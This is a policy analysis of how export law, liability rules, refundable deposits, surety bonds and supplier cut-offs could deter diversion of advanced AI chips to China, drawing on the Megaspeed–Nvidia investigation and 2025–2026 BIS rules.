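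He also examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on money-laundering rules, under which gatekeepers would report suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity. This would let the regulator use early doubts, but the immunity is hard to design. If it is narrow, a server builder admits to seeing a warning sign when it reports a buyer, and must then investigate more thoroughly than before. Broad immunity would let the builder file a report and ship the chips anyway, without worrying about liability. For chips, a sensible compromise would be to grant immunity only if the seller also holds the shipment for a fixed period while officials investigate.

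### When investigating makes a firm worse off

Strict liability has a less obvious weakness when a firm's own checks produce evidence against it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyses this problem for companies whose employees break the law.

In one example, five employees of a firm that doesn't monitor its staff commit an offence, and each has a one in five chance of being discovered. The firm can expect to pay one fine. If it monitors its staff, only three commit the offence, but the chance of discovery rises to one half, partly because investigators can seize the firm's records. The firm can then expect to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't change the firm's choice, because the expected fines rise in proportion whether or not it monitors.

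The same thing could happen to the server builder. Its checks create files on every buyer, including the five smugglers they miss. If those files raise the chance of a fine for each of the five from 15% to 50%, the builder would expect to pay $670 million, made up of $500 million in fines and $170 million for checking. It would expect to pay $600 million if it never checked. The two options cost the same when the chance of a fine is 43%.

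Arlen and Kraakman add that employees can work this out too. A compliance department may threaten to investigate every suspicious sale, but the sales staff will doubt the threat if carrying it out would mainly hurt the company.

Their preferred solution is a high fine with a large reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report. If builders that do so pay $100 million instead of $200 million for each diversion they miss, checking costs $420 million ($250 million in expected fines and $170 million in other costs), which is again cheaper than doing nothing.

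Arlen and Kraakman would set the reduced fine at the harm from an offence divided by the chance of discovery. If each diversion does $50 million of harm and investigators find half, the reduced fine is $100 million, and the builder pays, on average, for all the harm it fails to prevent. If the fine were removed completely, the builder could ignore any diversion its checks miss, which is the main fault of the negligence rule. BIS's halved penalty for self-disclosure is similar, although it rewards reporting violations more clearly than looking for them.

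One cheaper remedy, discussed in Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), is to give firms a legal privilege over their internal audits, so that investigators cannot use them as evidence. Some American states did this for environmental audits. The privilege would suit a chip register badly, because the audits contain the information the register needs.

### What US export law counts as knowledge

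Under US export law, civil fines for shipping without a required licence don't depend on intent. But many shipments that needed no licence for their stated destination, such as those to ordinary Malaysian buyers before November 2026, broke the law only if the seller knew the chips would go on to China.

A seller who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it. Officials can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. A seller who refuses to open a letter to avoid learning what it says therefore loses the protection that a rule requiring actual knowledge would give.

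A seller can still benefit from not knowing which buyers are smugglers. The server builder may know that about 20 of its 100 buyers are smugglers, but the chance that any particular buyer is one is only 20%, which few people would call highly probable. The builder can therefore be virtually certain that some of its chips will reach China without "knowing" that the chips in any particular sale will.

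If a seller sees a warning sign, or "red flag", it must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the seller can't resolve the matter, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects it to request an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer tells it. Much therefore depends on which red flags are on the official list, which smugglers can also read.

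A presumption of diversion goes further because it changes who loses when evidence is missing. In a civil case, BIS normally has to show that its version of events is more likely than the seller's. If nobody knows where the chips went, the seller wins, so it gains from poor records. Under the presumption, the seller would lose unless it could show where the chips were, so it would have a reason to keep good records. The November 2026 rule applies this idea to suppliers whose data-centre customers won't identify their tenants.

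BIS can also remove doubt by publishing guidance on how it interprets the rules, as it did on 31 May 2026 for buyers with Chinese parent companies. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Malaysia. Sellers must therefore trace a buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent. Published guidance matters most in criminal cases, which depend on whether the seller acted wilfully. After the May 2026 guidance, a seller would find it harder to claim that it thought only the buyer's own address mattered.

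Checking for a parent company can still miss other kinds of control. A Chinese company might lend a data-centre firm the money to buy chips and then rent most of them, without owning any shares in the firm.

### Why foundries have to assume the worst

A dishonest designer may tell a foundry that a powerful AI chip is something harmless. BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It adopted its strongest presumption after red flags like this one had failed.

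A designer could avoid this by ordering chips with 45 billion transistors each and paying another company to package two together. BIS also found that some chips below the limit were powerful enough to need a licence on their own. Foundries often couldn't investigate further, because their contracts could prevent them from analysing a customer's design files. Even an open design file doesn't readily show how fast the finished chip will be.

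In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the starting point. A foundry must treat any logic chip made with an advanced process, roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, as a restricted data-centre chip. It needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- the designer is on BIS's approved list or meets its criteria for an authorised designer
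- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors
- a packaging company approved by BIS confirms that the finished product is within the limits on transistors and memory.

The new test relies on facts these firms can check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packaging company, so it no longer has to guess what the customer intends. The presumption also means that a foundry gains nothing by asking no questions, because it then needs a licence to ship the chip.

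Counting transistors doesn't fully prevent deception, because the count shows how large a chip is but not who will end up using it. In November 2026, BIS stopped accepting the count alone for designers in China, other countries it considers risky, and the five countries newly subject to licensing, which include Singapore. These designers must generally be approved or authorised, according to National Law Review (2026). The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by opening a design office in Europe. A foundry must now check each design customer's location and parent separately.

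The tighter rule also affects honest firms. A Singaporean company designing a modest phone chip could previously rely on the foundry's count, but now it generally needs approved or authorised status of its own. Such a rule is easier to justify for foundries than it would be for retailers, because there are few foundries and each deals with a limited number of designers.

Under a register for AI safety, the law could also presume that a registered chip had been diverted if its owner couldn't produce it, or its repair or disposal record, within 30 days. This would work inside the United States, where a test based on "knowledge" of a forbidden destination doesn't apply because nothing is exported. Under a treaty, governments would have to agree on what happens if a state can't account for its chips, and few would accept an automatic finding that they had cheated.

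### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singaporean data-centre firm, shows how hard it can be to establish what a seller knew. US authorities have announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion.

7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business with state investors, spun off Megaspeed in 2023. Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. At $40,000 each, that would be about 50,000 chips. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that may have served Chinese companies remotely. This wasn't necessarily unlawful, but it could have been if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of *New York Times* reporting.

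In September 2024 an American official visited the data centre of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and found some of the chips still in their boxes. Officials suspected that the chips might go on to China but had no firm proof. After the visit they told Nvidia of their concerns, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of the same reporting.

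Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 16 November 2026. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

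The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix went on receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing, from Nvidia or through others. Nvidia responds that the Commerce Department had allowed it to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has asked whether the "no sell" listing covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The Commerce Department did not address this in its statement, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

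Under a knowledge rule, Nvidia's liability would depend on the date of each sale. A huge order from a new company with Chinese origins was arguably a red flag from the start, but it didn't make diversion highly probable. After officials shared their suspicions, Nvidia would have found it harder to claim it saw no warning signs, even though the officials lacked proof. After June 2025, prosecutors could cite the "no sell" listing as evidence that Nvidia had doubts. Permission from the Commerce Department, if Nvidia can prove it, would be a strong defence.

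The listing also shows a drawback of making liability depend on what the seller knew. Regulators want a chip maker to cut off customers it doubts, but listing a customer creates a dated record of those doubts. A cautious lawyer might prefer to leave the customer off the list and quietly let its orders lapse. Counting such a listing in the seller's favour when setting a fine would help, at least if the seller really did stop selling to that customer.

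Under a negligence rule, a court would ask whether Nvidia had checked Megaspeed carefully enough. Nvidia says it confirmed that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, and in December 2025 it said an internal review had found no diversion. But UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and was its largest customer, neither of which a list of shareholders would show. A reasonable seller would probably have looked further before selling $2 billion worth of chips. If the harm from diversion equals the chips' value, spending $1 million on extra checks is worthwhile if it lowers the probability that all the chips are diverted by at least 0.05 percentage points. Nvidia may have made such checks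 without publishing them.

Under strict liability, Nvidia would have to pay if its chips had reached China unlawfully, whether or not it was at fault. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction, so it would be $4 billion on $2 billion of sales. The government would still have to prove the diversion, which it has not done publicly in more than two years of investigation. A presumption of diversion would have made more difference, because Megaspeed or its supplier would have had to show where the chips were.

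BIS could also have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but never did. Anyone selling to the company would then have needed a licence, making Nvidia's knowledge almost irrelevant. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months, according to RedState, a conservative outlet. In a letter of 15 November 2026, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The joint statement doesn't explain the decision not to list Megaspeed. Nvidia's "no sell" list bound only Nvidia, whereas a government listing would have applied to every distributor and server builder with Nvidia chips in stock.

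## Refundable deposits and bonds on chips

Under any liability rule, the government has to prove its case and then collect the money. A refundable deposit is collected in advance, and a chip's owner has to keep the register accurate to get the money back.

Under OHGOOD's proposal, the maker pays a deposit of about 5% of a chip's price when it produces the chip. Whoever the register lists as the owner gets the money back in instalments, for example a fifth each year for five years. Inspectors check a random sample of entries, and an owner whose entries are wrong forfeits part of the deposit. Only the chip makers have to agree to pay, so the scheme should be easier to start than a treaty among all the countries that buy chips.

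### What the deposit costs

On a $40,000 chip, the deposit is $2,000 and each instalment is $400. The maker would presumably add the $2,000 to the price, so the buyer would in effect lend it to the register. If the buyer's money costs 10% a year and the register pays no interest, the value of the five instalments on the day of purchase is

400/1.1 + 400/1.1^2 + 400/1.1^3 + 400/1.1^4 + 400/1.1^5 = $1,516

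An owner that never makes a mistake therefore loses about $484 a chip, or 1.2% of the price. A data centre that spends $400 million on 10,000 chips deposits $20 million, gets back $4 million a year and loses about $4.8 million in interest in total. If its cost of capital is only 5% a year, it loses about $2.7 million. The register could remove most of this cost by paying interest on deposits.

If the data centre sells a chip after two years, $1,200 of the deposit remains. The buyer can claim that money only once the register lists the sale, so the buyer has a reason to report it, much as Chilean firms have a reason to ask for tax receipts. The maker has the opposite incentive, because leaving a chip off the register saves it $2,000, so someone would still have to compare the maker's reports with the foundry's count.

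### Missing chips and unclaimed money

The hypothetical reseller with $100 million worth of chips would have $5 million on deposit. Its owners could empty the company's bank account and dissolve the company, but they couldn't take the deposit. If they diverted the chips and never claimed the refund, they would lose the $5 million without a trial.

Unclaimed instalments also help investigators decide which chips to check. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips but claims the yearly $400 instalment for only 9,400. An honest firm is unlikely to leave $240,000 uncollected, and investigators can use the register to identify the other 600 chips. A yearly instalment would reveal the gap too late to stop a shipment, so paying $100 every three months would be better.

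A smuggler will claim the refund instalments if doing so only requires a form. The register should therefore pay only when the chip itself returns a signed, timed reply from its declared site. A smuggler would then have to give up the money or find a way to fake the reply.

Smugglers could also report diverted chips as scrapped and claim the rest of the deposit. Bottle deposits avoid this problem because shops refund the money only when they get the empty bottle back. A register could likewise refund the rest of a chip's deposit only after an approved recycler has received the chip and checked its identifier.

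### Would 5% stop a smuggler?

Reported prices suggest it wouldn't. In July 2025, servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips sold in China for $420,000 to $490,000, about 50% above the standard price, according to DigiTimes. Resellers also valued servers with eight H200s at 50% above the official Chinese list price while Chinese customs held up legal imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*.

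The premium on newer chips has been much higher. Chinese traders told the *Financial Times* that the price of a DGX B300 server, which contains eight chips, had risen in six months from 4 million yuan (about $550,000) to over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*. The server sells for about $400,000 in the United States, so the premium over the American price rose from about $150,000 to $700,000. A 5% deposit on the American price would be $20,000.

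The table shows the deposit needed to cancel the gain from diverting a $40,000 chip before the first refund. The third column assumes the smuggler always loses the deposit, because an owner can claim it only if the chip is in the right place. The fourth assumes the smuggler loses it only if investigators discover the diversion, which they have a 15% chance of doing. The last column shows the interest an honest owner would lose on the deposit in the third column, at 10% a year with five yearly refunds.

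| Premium | Gain per chip | Deposit if loss is certain | Deposit if the chance of loss is 15% | Honest owner's lost interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 | $480 |
| 30% | $12,000 | $12,000 | $80,000 | $2,900 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $133,000 | $4,800 |
| 175% | $70,000 | $70,000 | $467,000 | $16,900 |

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because smugglers share the premium with middlemen and pay for freight, and some also fear prison. But even if smuggling costs used up half of a 50% premium, the deposit would have to be $10,000, five times what OHGOOD suggests. At the B300's premium, honest buyers would have to deposit more than the price of the chip.

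Smugglers might also pass the cost of the deposit on to their customers. OODA Loop attributes the rise in the B300's price to strong Chinese demand and an American crackdown on smuggling, which suggests buyers will pay more when chips become harder to get. A $20,000 deposit could raise the black-market price and reduce the number of chips sold without ending the trade.

A large deposit would cost honest owners much less if it were held only briefly. At 10% a year, $20,000 held for three months costs about $470 in interest, roughly the same as $2,000 repaid over five years. The register could return most of the money once the chips had been running at their declared site for three months. A smuggler could still wait and then ship the chips to China, but would first need a building with enough power to run them, which a shell company that only relabels boxes doesn't have.

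Old chips need some protection from smuggling too. Chinese buyers have paid up to $82,000 for servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip, after prices roughly tripled from late the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. OHGOOD's register would have returned the whole deposit by the time a chip was that old. It could instead keep the $2,000 until the owner scraps the chip, but if it held the deposit for eight years, the lost interest would more than double, to about $1,070.

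### Why a small deposit can still be useful

A careless owner has much less to gain than a smuggler. Suppose it takes ten minutes and costs $10 a year to keep a chip's entry correct. An owner of 10,000 chips would save $100,000 a year by neglecting the register, but would put $4 million in refunds at risk. Most firms would pay someone to keep the entries correct. Investigators would also have fewer false leads to follow, because there would be fewer honest mistakes.

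However, the forfeit must be large enough to make accurate entries worth keeping. Suppose inspectors sample 150 of the 10,000 chips and find three wrong entries. If the owner forfeits this year's instalment only on those three, it loses $1,200. Because only 1.5% of the chips are sampled, the expected loss on each wrong entry is $6, less than the $10 it costs to keep the entry right. The register should instead apply the sample's 2% error rate to all 10,000 chips, which would make the forfeit $80,000. An owner that thought the sample overstated its error rate could ask for a full count.

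### What bonds have done elsewhere

Governments already use bonds (financial guarantees that a firm will meet an obligation) to deal with polluters that go bankrupt or disappear. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) reviews the American rules, which cover landfills, mines, oil wells and ships, among other things. It cites a government study of 40 medium-sized waste-disposal firms, 37 of which had expected obligations greater than their net worth. If these firms failed without a guarantee, the public would probably have to pay for much of the clean-up.

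The best evidence that such rules change behaviour comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then produced less and had much better environmental records, and that most of the lost production moved to larger, cleaner firms. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers but barely changed among large ones, and that the small firms with the worst records left the market. These results fit the explanation that small drillers had been taking risks because they could avoid paying for the damage.

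The drillers mostly caused harm by cutting corners, whereas chip smugglers break the law deliberately. The Texan result is therefore better evidence about careless brokers than about criminal ones. Still, a requirement that drives out the worst firms would be valuable in the chip trade too.

Guarantees can also be too small to cover the cost of cleanup, as they were in Texas. In fiscal year 2015, the state collected an average of $2,707 for each well that insolvent operators had abandoned, but plugging a well cost it $17,012, according to the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* argues that many requirements for such guarantees are failing in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

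Resale can weaken a guarantee further. Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman studied wells in four American states for *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026). They found that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells sold to small firms were especially likely to stay unplugged. One possible reason is that large firms sell old wells to companies that can avoid the cost of plugging them by going bankrupt.

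One advantage of a chip deposit is that the money stays with the register when the chip is sold. But a deposit large enough to deter Microsoft from misreporting may be too small to deter the broker that buys Microsoft's old chips. The register could require the broker to add to the deposit before approving the sale.

Large deposits would also shut out some honest firms. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) makes this objection to minimum asset requirements, which exclude firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause on average but not for the worst accident. An honest distributor with $5 million could not put down $50 million on a $100 million order, even for a week. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) lists such liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions as three limits on bonds.

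### Surety and insurance

A firm without enough cash for a deposit could buy a surety bond, in which another company, often an insurer, promises to pay if the firm doesn't. Boyd explains that the price is usually a percentage of the amount guaranteed and depends mainly on the firm's risk of bankruptcy. If the price were 2% a year, a $20,000 bond on a chip would cost $400 a year, while a cash deposit of the same size would cost $2,000 a year in lost interest at 10%. A new trading company with no assets would probably have to pay much more for a bond or put up cash as security.

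The surety would therefore have its own reason to find out who is behind a broker, which would save the government some work. But it might also refuse to cover honest small firms. In 2003, supporters of a bill to relax the Texas rules said many small producers couldn't get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

Another drawback of surety bonds is that owners have no yearly refund to claim, so the government can't use unclaimed refunds to spot chips that may be missing. It can collect from the surety only after it discovers a diversion some other way. A small cash deposit on every chip, plus a surety bond for exports to risky places, would keep this warning sign without tying up as much money. The rules Boyd reviewed often let rich firms show their accounts instead of buying a guarantee. Microsoft can certainly pay a fine, but if it were exempt from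 the cash deposit, the government would lose the warning sign for its chips.

Insurance suits accidents better than smuggling. It could cover theft, fire or a clerk's mistakes, but an insurer that paid fines for deliberate diversion would make diversion less risky, and Shavell notes that courts may refuse to enforce such policies. Even for accidents, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful only if insurers can observe how careful they are. An insurer could easily check whether a data centre's chips respond to location signals, but would find it harder to check how thoroughly a broker questions its buyers.

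Boyd warns that some insurance policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Such a policy would be of little use if investigators found the missing chips three years later, so a register should require cover for anything that happened during the policy, whenever it is discovered.

### Who holds the money

If makers sold a million $40,000 chips a year, they would pay $2 billion a year into the fund, which would level off at about $6 billion after five years. At 4% interest, the fund would then earn $240 million a year, more than BIS's 2024 budget. An agency would have a reason to delay refunds if it kept the interest, and to find fault with honest owners if it kept forfeited deposits.

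Boyd's safeguards for cash guarantees would help. Under them, an independent financial institution manages the account, nobody can change the terms without the regulator's approval, and the firm gets back whatever is left. For chips, an outside body should also hear appeals, and forfeited money should go to the general budget.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may limit the design. A chip maker might argue that an interest-free deposit on exported chips alone is such a tax. A deposit on every chip, exported or not, would be easier to defend, and an AI safety register would need to cover domestic chips anyway. A developer that hid 50,000 chips in the US and couldn't claim the refunds would lose $100 million.

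A government that hid chips from its treaty partners could easily afford to lose that much. The other side could still tell from the unclaimed instalments how many chips were missing, if a neutral bank held the deposits and published the totals. Chips that a country made in secret would not appear in those totals, because nobody would have paid a deposit on them.

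## Access to chips as reward and penalty

A deposit puts at risk money that a firm has already paid. A supplier or a government can also put a firm's future profits at risk, by refusing to let it buy any more chips. A firm that cares only about money will then report honestly if

q × V > G

Here q is the chance that the firm loses its chip supply for cheating, V is the present value of its future business, and G is the one-off gain from cheating. Suppose a neocloud earns $10 million a year from its chips and expects to keep doing so indefinitely. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, the business is worth 10 ÷ 0.10 = $100 million. A 30% chance of losing its supply would then cancel a $30 million gain from diverting chips.

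The threat of losing access to chips can deter some firms that fines can't. A neocloud that bought its chips with borrowed money may have little left to pay a fine, but it still has a business to lose. Suppliers only have to stop selling to it, so nobody has to win a judgment against it or find its assets.

A lot depends on the firm's prospects, which the table varies while keeping the gain at $30 million.

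| The firm's prospects | Value of future business | Chance of cut-off needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year indefinitely | $100 million | 30% |
| The same, growing by 5% a year | $200 million | 15% |
| $10 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 20% | $50 million | 60% |
| $10 million a year for three more years | $25 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Set up for a single deal | Nothing | Even certainty is not enough |

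Cutting off a smuggler's shell company may still stop its next shipment, but the threat of being cut off won't change how it behaves. Short bans are also a weak deterrent. Losing two years of business costs the neocloud about $17 million, so even if the firm were certain to be caught, a ban would have to last nearly four years to cancel the gain.

Suppliers can act on weaker evidence than a court would need. This makes a cheating firm more likely to be penalized, but suppliers will also sometimes cut off honest firms. If an honest neocloud faces a 5% chance of losing its supply by mistake and a dishonest one faces a 30% chance, cheating adds only 25 percentage points to the risk. If losing supply would cost the firm $100 million, the expected cost of cheating is $25 million, which is less than the gain from cheating.

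A firm that can no longer buy chips has less reason to report on the ones it still owns. A register should therefore include a way to regain access, for example by letting the firm buy again once inspectors have found every chip it bought earlier.

### Exemptions for firms that report

The November 2026 remote-access rule offers easier access in return for information. Exporters can skip its licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other listed countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and they file monthly reports. National Law Review lists what these must contain:

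- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock code and export-control classification
- its total processing performance (TPP)
- the quantity and the date of the transaction.

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so an exporter has about a month to report a sale made on the 1st but perhaps only a day to report one made on the 31st.

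Exporters have a strong incentive to file the report, because one that doesn't file loses its exemption from the licence requirement. If a licence took three months, the delay on a $400 million order would cost about $10 million in interest at 10% a year, while a clerk could probably complete the report in an afternoon. An exporter that shipped with neither the exemption nor a licence would risk the usual penalties.

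BIS could get more information from this bargain. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, and nobody has to confirm later that the chips are still in place. If 10,000 chips went to a data centre in Johor in March, BIS would learn about the shipment but not whether the chips were still there in June. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter files the report, so BIS has no matching report from the recipient to compare it with. Adding each chip's serial number and a confirmation from the recipient would take little extra work and make the reports much more useful for a register.

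The exemption also depends on where a company is based, regardless of how well it keeps records, so a Malaysian neocloud with perfect records still needs a licence that an American one with poor records doesn't. An American headquarters is weak evidence of honesty, since the company that pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of Nvidia chips was Texan. Smugglers may now try to buy or set up companies based in America.

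Good records might help the Malaysian firm get a licence, but its application also depends on its government. BIS will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with BIS, according to Katten.

BIS treats the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight describes an exception there for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that BIS will review licence applications for the country with a presumption of approval. Approving companies by name could encourage accurate reporting more than a test based on where they are headquartered, provided that BIS bases approval on their records and withdraws it if those records are found to be false.

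BIS had a programme more like this until November 2026. From October 2024, a foreign data centre could apply to become a validated end user, which let it import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to accept security conditions, regular reporting and visits by US officials. ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* discusses the AI Diffusion Rule, which later combined this status with a three-tier ranking of countries. The November 2026 rule abolished the tiers and the data-centre programme, but kept an older, general programme for validated end users.

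Two years of a programme that changed halfway through provide little evidence of whether it made data centre operators more honest. The older programme shows the risk of rewards that depend on politics. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chip makers, had validated status for their factories in China, but in August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw that status, describing the move as closing a loophole.

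Firms have less reason to earn a reward if they expect to lose it whatever they do. Suppose the neocloud thinks there is a one in five chance each year that a policy change will end its access. Its future business is then worth only about $27 million, so even the certainty of being cut off would not outweigh a $30 million gain.

Customs services have run similar schemes for longer. The US Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) began after the September 2001 attacks. Members meet security standards and let officials visit, and in return customs inspects their cargo less often. Nvidia's *Security and Compliance* page lists CTPAT and its Indian counterpart among the company's compliance offerings.

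The economist Winston Harrington explained in 1988 why such schemes might work even when fines are small. An agency can check firms with good records more lightly than firms with bad records, so a firm that breaks the rules loses its easy treatment as well as paying the fine. If trusted status saves an importer $2 million a year, that status is worth $20 million at a 10% discount rate. A 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $1 million, far more than the $17,412 maximum penalty for filing trade data late.

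There is little evidence that trusted-trader schemes improve compliance. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2017 that customs data were too unreliable to show whether CTPAT members were getting the benefits they had been promised. Even with better data, a low rate of violations among members could simply reflect that careful firms are more likely to join. BIS could better test whether such a scheme works for chips by choosing some qualified data centres by lottery, admitting them a year before the others, and comparing how many chips inspectors can find in each group.

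### Blacklists and new names

BIS has two main ways to cut off a company's access to goods covered by US export rules. A denial order bars the company from any transaction involving those goods and bars others from supplying them to it. BIS can impose one as a punishment, or temporarily to prevent an imminent violation. The Entity List instead requires suppliers to apply for a licence to supply a listed company, often with a presumption that BIS will refuse.

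In 2018, a denial order forced the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which depended on American chips, to stop its main operations within a month. ZTE had earlier admitted shipping American equipment illegally to Iran, and BIS had suspended the seven-year order as part of a settlement. BIS activated it in April after ZTE falsely told the agency that it had punished the employees responsible. ZTE lost far more by making the false report than it would have by admitting that it hadn't punished them. But President Trump intervened, and in July BIS lifted the order in return for ZTE paying another $1 billion and putting $400 million in escrow.

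The Megaspeed case was much slower. BIS put the company and six firms linked to it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. Such a delay weakens the threat because the firm keeps earning in the meantime. If the hypothetical neocloud expected two more years of business before any cut-off, the chance needed to deter it would rise from 30% to 36%.

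Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Its argument is stronger for top chips. The new country rule would have BIS consider Megaspeed's applications case by case, but Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the listing creates a presumption of denial.

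BIS also listed one of Megaspeed's lenders, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Apex had lent money through Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security. Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and says Apex never diverted any chips. If BIS is right, listing lenders could be effective, because a bank or large technology company has far more future business to lose than the data centre it finances. Katten already advises lenders to check for export-control risks before they fund a data centre abroad.

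A company can escape a blacklist by starting again under another name. The United States blacklisted Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers, in 2019. Within months, former Sugon executives had founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers, as *The New York Times* reported in 2024. BIS added Nettrix to the Entity List in March 2025, more than five years after it was founded. A rule that covered only subsidiaries would not have caught Nettrix, because former Sugon executives could run it without Sugon owning it.

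Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when online traders can take a new name for free, newcomers have to earn trust slowly, or traders won't value the reputations they already have. Chip suppliers could apply this by limiting how much a new company may buy. If a newcomer could buy only $5 million worth of chips in its first year, diverting all of them at a 30% premium would earn it $1.5 million. Diverting $100 million worth would take 20 new companies, each with its own know-your-customer check. The limit would also slow the growth of honest start-ups, unless they could offer a large deposit instead.

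### Nvidia's conditions for neoclouds

Nvidia can cut off a customer without waiting for the government. On 30 November 2026, it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking where chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers "some" of these providers, but The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* mentions no such limit. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery.

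The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is a useful start but not a large number, since Megaspeed alone may have bought about 50,000.

TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties for a neocloud that refuses, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company gave no starting date. The obvious penalty is to reject the neocloud's next order. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list after someone blocked inspections of some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

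Stopping sales to a customer that blocks an inspection is sensible, because Nvidia doesn't have to prove diversion and the customer gains nothing by keeping inspectors out. But a neocloud can't take the penalty into account if it doesn't know about it. Nvidia could publish how long a chip can go without reporting before the customer's next order is withheld, and how the customer can appeal.

Refusing an order costs Nvidia little while other customers are waiting for the same chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of them, has reportedly sold out its most advanced processes through 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026). If supply exceeded demand, Nvidia would lose a sale each time it refused an order. Nvidia also has a longer-term reason to keep the neoclouds in business. ChinaTalk's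 *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* suggests that Nvidia turned towards Asian neoclouds and China because it feared depending on a few very large customers.

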